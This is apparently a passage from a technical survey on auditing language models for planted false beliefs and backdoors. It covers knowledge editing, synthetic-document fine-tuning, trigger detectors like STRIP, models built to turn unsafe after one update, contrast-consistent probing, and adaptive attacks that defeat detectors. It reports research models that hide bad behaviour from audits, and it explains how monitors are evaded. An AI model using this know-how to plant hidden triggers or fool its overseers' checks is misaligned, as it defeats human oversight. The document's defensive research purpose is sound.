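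A shallow edit therefore leaves contradictions that entailment probes can find, though not every failure is a contradiction. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5 percent, gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5 percent, and declined to answer in 45 percent. If half of all probes fail and 55 percent of those failures conflict with the planted fact, ten probes would produce at least one conflict about 96 percent of the time, assuming the failures are independent. They would do so less often if the failures cluster.

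False alarms are harder to estimate from this experiment because it left out questions that the unedited model got wrong. LLaMA correctly answered only 44 percent of the questions about recently added facts, compared with 87 percent of those about popular subjects. Probes about obscure subjects would therefore turn up many wrong answers even without tampering. Edits to facts about popular subjects are also easier to expose. After ROME edited GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject.

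Later research found similar weaknesses. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, report that edited models with near-perfect scores on conventional tests are still prone to giving the original fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests edited models by turning the edited answer into a statement, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asking whether it is true. The models did far worse on this than on the original question.

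A false statement in the prompt can spread further than an edit to the weights. Cohen and colleagues left LLaMA unedited and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. Its average accuracy was 29 points higher than when they edited it with ROME. A poisoned passage that a model retrieves might therefore leave fewer contradictions than a direct edit.

### Facts taught through documents

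A trainer can plant a fact more thoroughly through synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts set in a world where the fact is true, and the trainer fine-tunes the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with direct editing and prompting, using 24 false facts and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact.

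The planted facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others were about earlier events or technical details. The most absurd contradicted basic knowledge; one was that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

Three sets of tests measured how deeply each fact had taken hold:

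- **Spread:** The model wrote code, explained consequences and made rough estimates that depended on the fact. If it had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, it might estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Challenge:** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text containing the planted fact, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
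- **Internal resemblance:** Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, tried to separate the planted facts from true ones.

Direct editing did badly throughout, even when the researchers broke each false story into many single-sentence edits. Adding more rewordings of each edit did not reliably help, so an attacker may not be able to remove the contradictions by making more edits. Prompted models applied the false facts to related questions but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on documents did well at both, except with the most absurd facts. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference when the researchers tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six facts.

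Training on varied documents teaches the model the consequences of a planted fact as well as the fact itself. When Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of a single description instead, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Varied documents come close to producing a falsehood so consistent with the model's other answers that entailment probes cannot expose it.

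Questioning could still expose the absurd facts. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A check comparing the two answers would find the contradiction.

The linear probes detected more, but standard ones, trained on ordinary true and false statements, mostly classified the planted facts as true. For a harder test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and added 20 facts that they had not planted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. These probes identified the absurd and technical falsehoods and two of the five false events from before the training cutoff. They missed the other three and all the false events from after the cutoff.

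Planted facts about events after the model's knowledge cutoff are especially hard to detect because the model has no earlier knowledge that they could contradict. An attacker would also have good reason to choose plausible facts. The probes that detected other planted facts required access to activations and a labelled set of planted facts, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

### Side effects of planting a fact

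An auditor who does not know which fact to ask about could look for side effects on other answers. The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports such a test on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A linear probe estimated how strongly each model treated a statement as true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.90 on obvious truths and 0.02 on obvious falsehoods, a gap of 0.88. Training on any one of three absurd facts reduced the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations left it unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so a narrower gap may only mean that someone has trained the model on an unusual subject.

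The planted facts also spread unevenly to related statements. After training on false baking advice, the 8-billion-parameter model's score for the advice rose by 0.38, while its average score for related statements fell by 0.02. In the smaller model, the score rose by 0.53 for the advice and 0.27 for the related statements. The advice, if true, would make the related statements more likely but not certain, so a model could affirm the advice and deny the statements without contradicting itself.

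Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training models on documents about one false fact also made them worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. An auditor could test for this without knowing the planted fact, though a decline in this ability would only show that something had disturbed the model.

The same researchers also trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact placed in a marked field at the start of the prompt. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in that field as its own knowledge. With 10,000 training facts, it did so in 86 percent of answers to simple questions, compared with 9 percent for the original model. Its behavior without the field depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. At the rate the researchers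 chose, the model was no more likely than before training to adopt a false fact, but at two higher rates it began to believe the facts even without the field. At the chosen rate, ordinary questions would therefore not reveal what the model does when the field is present, and a hidden trigger poses the same problem.

### Outputs that stay the same under heavy noise

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) detects triggers in image classifiers by blending each input with other images and flagging it if the answer is unusually stable. The method relies on triggers being strong enough to determine the answer even after blending. One altered classifier in the paper read handwritten digits normally but answered "7" whenever a small square appeared in the corner. When a clean picture of an 8 is blended with pictures of other digits, the answer changes from blend to blend, but if the picture contains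 the square, the answer stays "7".

STRIP blends each incoming image with N others and averages the entropy of the classifier's predictions:

H = (1/N) · Σₙ ( −Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ )

where yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for blend n. Strictly, this measures how uncertain the classifier is about each blend, not whether all the blends get the same label, but a strong trigger produces both certainty and agreement. The operator sets the threshold from clean images alone. In one test on photographs, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 should flag about 1 percent of them. At that false positive rate, STRIP missed none of the triggered images in four of five tests and 1.85 percent in the fifth. Ten blends were enough in one test.

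STRIP relies on the trigger working on almost any input. Gao and colleagues note that it may miss a trigger that works only on certain kinds of image. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports that STRIP separates inputs with strong triggers from clean inputs, but not inputs with weaker triggers.

Language models are harder to check this way. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a version of STRIP that mixes a prompt with unrelated text and measures the entropy of the first token of the reply. On prompts of 25 to 34 tokens, a tampered model's entropy was close to a clean model's. The tampered model's entropy dropped only on longer prompts, where the trigger worked more reliably.

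Some triggers turn off a model's refusals instead of forcing a fixed reply. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a test of a STRIP-like check on such a model. The check added "how do I learn to fly a kite?" to each prompt and measured how much the probabilities for the first word changed. The changes for prompts with the trigger overlapped heavily with those for prompts without it. This is to be expected, since a model that has stopped refusing still adapts its answer to the request.

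Other detectors look for uniformity within a single response. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, observed that a tampered model writes its planted text with abnormally high and steady confidence. Their detector monitors token probabilities within a short moving window, so it needs no repeated queries and adds almost no delay. If half the tokens in ordinary text had a probability above 0.99, and tokens were independent, all ten tokens in a ten-token window would exceed that threshold about once in 1,000 windows. But real tokens are not independent, and a famous quotation could produce the same pattern as a planted sentence.

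*Propaganda AI* (2025) proposes RAVEN, which looks for subjects on which one model's answers have low semantic entropy but differ from other models' answers. The comparison with other models helps exclude views that many models learned from the same texts. RAVEN only selects cases for review, because a model can give uniform answers for harmless reasons.

### Queries that never contain the trigger

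STRIP does not require guessing the trigger because the attacker has to include it in the input that STRIP examines. An auditor who tests a model before release does not see the attacker's inputs and has to choose the test queries. For any finite list of queries, a model could answer all of them as a clean model would and still misbehave on a query outside the list. Paraphrases and entailment probes lengthen the list but cannot cover every possible query.

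Random testing gives only limited assurance. If 10,000 randomly chosen queries reveal nothing, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 queries of that kind cause the bad behaviour. But an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time. Testing every possible trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, which would take about 4,000 years to test at 1,000 per second.

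*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that audits based only on outputs failed to find a backdoor without its trigger, but direct test queries revealed it once the trigger was known. Searching the training data may not uncover the trigger, because a model can learn one by generalising rather than by memorising examples of it. In an experiment quoted in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), a model was trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the first film's Terminator.

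### Changes that appear only after an update

Even unlimited queries cannot show how a model will behave after further training. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that two models can give identical answers to every possible query and still behave differently after the same update.

A model with two weights shows why. Suppose it multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. The weights 1 and 1 give the same outputs as 10 and 0.1, because both pairs multiply to 1. But a training step changes each weight in proportion to the other. For an input of 1, a step that lowers both weights of the first model from 1 to 0.99 changes its output from 1 to about 0.98. The same step lowers the second model's weights from 10 to 9.999 and from 0.1 to 0, so its output drops to 0. The proof uses matrices instead of single weights, chosen so that one update produces a particular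 forbidden answer.

The researchers also trained language models to behave well until an update. The training rewarded good answers from the current weights and bad answers from the weights that one step on 32 harmless examples would produce. These are the results for versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, in percent:

| Data used for the single update | Safe replies to harmful requests | Trivia answers correct | Score on private facts |
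|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 95.4 | 54.9 | 0 |
| The 32 examples from training | 8.5 | 6.2 | 100 |
| Other examples from the same collection | 9.4 | 8.1 | 100 |
| A different collection of instructions | 22.3 | 52.6 | 100 |
| School arithmetic | 92.3 | 54.9 | 0 |

The ordinary Llama model gave safe replies to at least 97 percent of the same harmful requests before and after every update.

These language models were not identical to clean ones, so a sufficiently thorough test could in principle tell them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker could train the model to pass any fixed set of test questions. They built the weakness deliberately and do not claim that it arises in normal training. The result matters most to people who download a model and fine-tune it themselves. They could update a copy and repeat the checks, but they should update it on the data they plan to use,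 since the arithmetic update revealed almost nothing.

Further training can also expose a difference that nobody tried to hide. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable and useful to developers. They hoped this would keep the model from becoming more broadly misaligned if it later learned to reward hack. The model expressed the planted view when asked directly, in related tasks and in debates. After reinforcement learning on programming tasks with flawed tests, however, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. One of the three misalignment tests had already shown some bad behaviour before the reinforcement learning, but the model's answers about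 the planted view gave no sign that the documents would make the outcome worse.

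## Consistency inside the model: contrast-consistent probing

A check on a model's answers cannot expose a false account that is complete enough to cover every question. A check on the model's activations might in principle, even if the model gives the same false answer every time, as long as the activations represent the true one. This would help little against a false claim planted so thoroughly that the activations represent it as true, as often happened in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues.

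Each layer of a model turns every token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers normally set the weights using examples labelled true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which sets the weights without labels by requiring the probe's answers to be consistent with each other.

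### From contrast pairs to a probe

CCS has five steps:

1. Write out each of a set of yes/no questions twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true.
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the biggest difference within each pair would be the final word.
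4. Adjust the probe's weights to make two losses as small as possible across all the pairs.
5. Decide which end of the probe's scale means "true".

Write p⁺ for the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the probability it gives to the "No" version. The losses for one pair are

consistency loss = [ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]²

confidence loss = [ min(p⁺, p⁻) ]²

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The probabilities should sum to 1 but sum to 1.1, so the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The confidence loss keeps a probe from getting a perfect score by giving 0.5 to everything, because it raises that probe's total from 0 to 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, gets 0.85, and answers yes.

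The losses do not determine the answer in the fifth step. A probe that gave 0.2 and 0.9, instead of 0.9 and 0.2, would have the same total loss but answer no. Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one, which relies a little on labels, though the method is meant to work without them. They also describe a way to choose without labels, using questions joined by "and".

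### Ordinary and misleading prompts

The original tests covered six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as classifying reviews, completing stories and answering questions about a passage. The averages below leave out one model because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The last column shows how much accuracy varied with the wording of the prompt.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across wordings |
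|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted to be half yes and half no | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Probe trained on correct labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

A CCS probe trained on one dataset usually did about as well on the others, so it had not just learned something specific to one task. The probe beat T5's own answers by nearly 13 points but did 2 points worse than RoBERTa's.

One experiment bears on manipulation. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt, hoping that the model would imitate the errors. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell by 9.5 points. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the question, and a decoder, which writes the answer, and a probe can use the activations of either:

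| Source of the answer | Ordinary prompt (%) | Misleading prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA's own output | 80.4 | 70.9 |
| CCS on the encoder | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| CCS on the decoder | 81.0 | 73.5 |

The encoder probe stayed accurate while the output got worse, which is what a detector would need. The decoder probe lost almost as much accuracy as the output did, so the result depends on where in the network the probe is placed.

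It is also unclear whether the prompt misled the model in the intended way. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that the model behaved similarly when the opening questions had correct answers, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the false content, may have lowered its accuracy. They did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

### Any yes/no property fits the losses

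CCS rests on the idea that few things in a model's activations besides truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the losses do not single out truth at all. (The first author also led the work on semantic entropy.) Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If it does, let the probe give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version, and otherwise the reverse:

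| Question | Mentions an animal? | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is 7 a prime number? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both losses are zero, the best possible score. But the correct answer to both questions is yes, so the probe is right about cats and wrong about 7. Reversing its sign would make it right about 7 and wrong about cats.

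A second theorem shows that for any trained probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is another probe with the same loss that sorts the questions that way. A low loss is therefore not evidence that a probe has found what the model represents as true. The proof uses a corrected loss because the original slightly favours low probabilities.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. The probe that training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations, and that has to be measured.

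### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues asked models whether film reviews were positive, adding the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. Many of the probes, which were trained identically except for their starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

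A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert on reviews whom everybody copies, and gave her a random opinion of each film. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinions and did poorly on the reviews themselves. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs, since they could just be detecting whether her word, "positive" or "negative", matches the last word of the prompt. For a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, they had to repeat the opinion several times to get an equally clear effect.

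In a subtler test, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and always misclassifying texts about companies, but it didn't include her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies while staying accurate on other topics. These probes behave much like the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues feared, a reporter that gives somebody's beliefs instead of the facts.

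Burns argued that a model probably contains only a few truth-like features, so a further test could pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs can be consistent. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes extending the CCS loss from a statement and its negation to groups of related claims, each worded in several ways. This would exclude features that track irrelevant words such as "banana" and "shed", but a feature that represents someone else's coherent beliefs would still pass.

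The consistency loss may not be the main source of CCS's accuracy. Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the differences within contrast pairs vary most. In the original tests it averaged 70.1 percent accuracy, compared with 71.2 for CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on more answers than their accuracies alone would predict. The contrast pairs appear to matter more than the rule for combining them. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the information about the reviews, but CCS did not select it.

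### Normalising away the distraction

"Banana" can distract a probe that looks for differences within a pair, even though both halves contain the word. To explain this, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) propose in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a model may also represent combinations of features, such as whether a prompt contains "Banana" and also says "positive". Such a combination differs between the two halves, and subtracting a single average from the whole dataset does not remove it.

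Their remedy is to average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel out anything related to truth, and group the pairs by what remains. The "Banana" prompts ideally end up in one group and the "Shed" prompts in another. The method then normalises each group separately before training the probe. These are the accuracies on Mistral-7B:

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Probe trained on correct labels |
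|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Cluster normalisation corrects much of the problem when the distraction divides the prompts into groups, but it doesn't help when a prompt changes whose knowledge the model represents. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt introduced a careful professor, and cluster normalisation barely changed either score.

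Laurito and colleagues also found the original problem somewhat milder than reported. On Mistral-7B, few probes tracked Alice's opinion, although most still did badly on the reviews. The researchers could not reproduce the result about companies on three models.

### Models trained to err for Bob

Those experiments distract the probe without changing the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests probes on models that give wrong answers despite having the right ones. Its models were fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In one of the 12 datasets, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

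In the hardest test, probes trained on Alice's easy questions were applied to Bob's hard ones. A probe that reproduced Bob's errors would score an average AUROC of 0.53, and one with full access to the correct answers would score 0.87. The best supervised probe, which used contrast pairs as CCS does, closed 75 percent of this gap. CCS closed 54 percent, for an AUROC of about 0.71.

Since CCS needs no labels, it can be trained on every question, including those nobody can check. When Mallen and colleagues did this, CCS closed only 15 percent of the gap, and they conclude that it gains nothing directly from being unsupervised. Its performance also depended heavily on the prompt templates. On Mistral 7B, CCS closed 67 percent of the gap when every question used the same template and none of it when the templates varied. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness brought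 the figure back to 52 percent. CCS rarely switched to copying the model's false output, which supervised probes sometimes did in later layers.

The same activations can be used to flag a possible problem without identifying the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded probe outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from that pattern. With CCS probes, this method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90, and the best supervised probes reached 0.95.

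Bob's prompts all contained a different name from Alice's, so the alarm might have responded to the name instead of the errors. The results suggest that the name explains at most part of the alarm's performance. On the three datasets where the model behaved much the same for both characters, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.90, while on most of the others it was nearly perfect.

### Harmful statements and their opposites

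Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, turned the check on the probe itself. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Adding "Yes" and "No" to each statement gives four probabilities, which they combine into a contradiction index:

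CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

If the probe gives the two "Yes" versions 0.92 and 0.14, and the two "No" versions 0.08 and 0.86, the index is about 0.20. If it gives the "Yes" versions 0.85 and 0.88, and the "No" versions 0.15 and 0.12, it scores "Yes" above "No" for both statements, and the index is about 0.77. A second measure, polar consistency, is negative when the probe scores the safe statement higher with one ending and the harmful statement higher with the other.

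As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". On models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, this changed the contradiction index by an average of 0.32, while switching between two ways of writing genuine opposites changed it by 0.07. The probe was therefore responding to the negation and not just to the sentence's layout.

That partly answers the worry about arbitrary features, but a probe could still separate these pairs by how offensive they sound, regardless of what the model represents as true. Even in the larger models, only 28 percent of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75 percent accuracy. None of the experiments tested whether the measures change when someone manipulates a model.

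### Labels that predict one another

Burns is also among the researchers behind a more successful method that requires no labels, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It works with the model's output probabilities, not its activations. ICM looks for a set of true/false labels for a whole dataset such that the model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a labelled dataset D is

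U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. For instance, two different answers to the same sum cannot both be true.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway so that it can recover from early mistakes, but it does this less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

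| Task | CCS (%) | ICM (%) | Fine-tuning on human or correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The first two figures in the last column come from correct labels and the third from ordinary human judgements. ICM updates the model while CCS trains only a small probe on top of it, so the comparison between them is not entirely even. Wen and colleagues used ICM labels to help train a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and it matched a version trained with human labels on average.

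Logical consistency is again secondary. Without it, the search on the third task almost always gave every example the same label, but results on the second task were only moderately worse. The main term rewards labels that follow a single concept the model already has, but that concept need not be truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares this term to a standard shortcut in statistics, which approximates the joint probability of a set of values by predicting each value from the rest.

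Wen and colleagues showed the limit with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to connect the sun with quality, and ICM did no better than guessing.

### When something else stands out more than truth

ICM's good results came from datasets where truth or quality was the most prominent difference between examples. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets where it was not. They tested a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute, in which a model labels examples and then uses its own labels as the examples in the next prompt. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had found that the stand-in's labels were about as accurate as ICM's. *Three Concrete Challenges* also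 tests CCS, PCA and a supervised probe trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger.

When a prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the prompt had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when its tense was changed. Nearly every method sorted public statements about politics by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct.

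Another test was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, much as in security monitoring, where attacks are rare, no method trained on them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons, which never saw those examples, reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods where they have no answers to check against.

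### Probes trained on labelled lies

A supervised deception probe is trained on answers that researchers have labelled honest or deceptive. The labels guide it towards the relevant feature, but it may not transfer to lies unlike those in its training set. Activation probes detected the useless answers in *Strategic Dishonesty* but did much worse on Cooney and colleagues' trained liars than on their prompted ones. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reported an even larger drop for related probes that classify prompts as malicious or harmless. Accuracy was above 98 percent on new prompts from the training collections, but on two other collections the probes caught between 0 and 43 percent of malicious prompts. They also flagged most prompts in which the researchers had kept the phrasing but made the content harmless, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". When the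 researchers reworded those harmless prompts, the probes classified at least 82 percent of them correctly. The probes had evidently learned how the malicious collections were phrased, and labelled lies could also share phrasing that a deception probe would learn instead of deception. The results with Bob suggest that supervised probes are still the better choice where good labels exist, but neither supervised nor contrast-consistent probes have been reliable on unfamiliar cases.

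### Running a probe beside a working model

A trained CCS probe takes little compute to run. Each yes/no question requires two passes through the model, one with "yes" appended and one with "no", and no random sampling. But the operator needs access to the model's activations and a way to turn free text into yes/no claims. An alarm would fire whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's.

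The UnifiedQA figures give a rough idea of how such an alarm might perform. With ordinary prompts, the output was right 80.4 percent of the time and the encoder probe 82.1 percent. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 30 percent of questions without manipulation and about 36 percent with the misleading prompt, so an alarm would hardly change the odds of manipulation. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, the rates would be about 2 and 13 percent, and an alarm would multiply the odds by more than seven. The usefulness of the check depends heavily on how often the probe and the model make the same mistakes, which cannot be determined from their accuracy alone.

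This alarm detects false answers, so it would miss a jailbreak that produces accurate instructions. An operator could build the contrast pair from a different question, such as "Is this request harmful?", and check whether the probe's output stays the same when jailbreak text is added around the request. For a suspected injection, the question might be whether the user asked for the email that the agent is about to send.

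No published work seems to test CCS on either kind of attack. The nearest studies use labelled prompts. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports probes that predicted with over 80 percent accuracy whether a jailbreak would succeed on three models. Half the attempts in that test succeeded, and all the attack types had appeared in training. *JailbreakLens* (2024) uses a PCA probe much like the alternative to CCS, but sets its threshold from prompts already labelled safe or harmful.

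Injections may be especially difficult, because an email claiming that the user has approved a payment resembles a prompt that states Alice's opinion. But the researchers trained those probes on data that included Alice's opinions. An operator could train a probe on clean questions beforehand, and CCS did much better on Bob's questions when it had not been trained on them. A direct test would train a probe on clean questions and then measure whether it is still accurate when the model's input includes the false claim of approval.

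## Tests by attackers who know the check

Most detection rates reported so far are averages over fixed collections of attacks, written before the test and often before the detector existed. But a claim that a system is secure is about the best attack that anyone will find once the detector is in place.

An attacker who knows the check can have a much higher success rate than a test on a fixed collection of attacks suggests, even using only attacks from that collection. Suppose a detector stops 99 of 100 known jailbreak wrappers, so the attack success rate on the collection is 1 percent. An attacker who finds out which wrapper still works can use it every time. Unintentional errors don't raise this problem. A model does not change its mistakes to avoid the detector, so past mistakes are a reasonable guide to future ones.

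Security researchers therefore ask for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and revises the attack after each failure. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), which adopts this standard, notes that prompts from a fixed set do not change in response to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves Second* that even a good test cannot prove a defence robust, and can only show that the strongest attacks the testers could mount failed to break it.

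### The precedent in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers had already gone through this. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed to detect such images by comparing the classifier's prediction on the original with its predictions on simplified copies, for instance with fewer shades of colour or with the pixels smoothed. If the classifier gives class i the probability pᵢ on the original and qᵢ on a copy, the score is

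score = Σᵢ | pᵢ − qᵢ |

which runs from 0 to 2. The detector flags the image if the largest score for any copy passes a threshold. On handwritten digits, it caught 98 percent of successful attacks from a fixed collection and flagged 4 percent of ordinary images. On two sets of colour photographs it caught about 85 percent.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) then searched for altered images that the classifier would mislabel in the same way with and without the simplification. They succeeded for every image they tried, both digits and small photographs. The altered photographs had an average detector score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the untouched ones. Lower scores mean more consistent predictions, so the altered photographs were more consistent on average than the untouched ones.

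Xu and colleagues replied that the attack worked only 68 percent of the time on digits with their newer classifier and a stricter threshold. When they also limited how far any pixel could change, it worked at most 1 percent of the time. The limit is reasonable for images, since a person may notice a badly distorted digit. However, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger attack settings got past the detector with little visible distortion. Jailbreaks have no comparable limit, since a prompt can be as long and strange as the attacker likes, and often no person reads it before it reaches the model.

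In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors. One, which closely resembles resampling, runs the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off and flags the image if the predictions vary. Its score, like semantic entropy, is zero when every run gives the same answer.

The detector still caught 60 percent of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed to evade it, which on its own would have suggested a fairly robust defence. They then looked for images that fooled many randomly reduced versions of the classifier at once, and 98 percent of these evaded the detector. The necessary changes were nearly twice as large on digits and five times as large on photographs, where they remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

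### An effect that survives on average

The attack that worked is an example of a general method. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use it against defences that alter their inputs at random. Let T be the defender's distribution of alterations, t one alteration drawn from it, and S(t(x)) equal to 1 if input x still has the attacker's intended effect after that alteration and 0 if it does not. The attacker looks for the x that maximises

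E[ S(t(x)) ], averaged over t drawn from T

An attacker who knows the check can sample some alterations to estimate the share of altered copies on which the attack survives. The attacker needs to know only roughly what kind of alterations the defender will draw, not the exact ones.

An attack must survive on a larger share of altered copies to evade a check that looks for any disagreement than to win a majority vote. An attack that survives on 70 percent of copies wins a majority vote over ten copies, as in SmoothLLM, about 85 percent of the time. A detector like JailGuard can raise an alarm if a single copy gives a different result, and all eight copies of this attack would agree only about 6 percent of the time. For all eight to agree 92 percent of the time, the attack would have to survive on 99 percent of copies.

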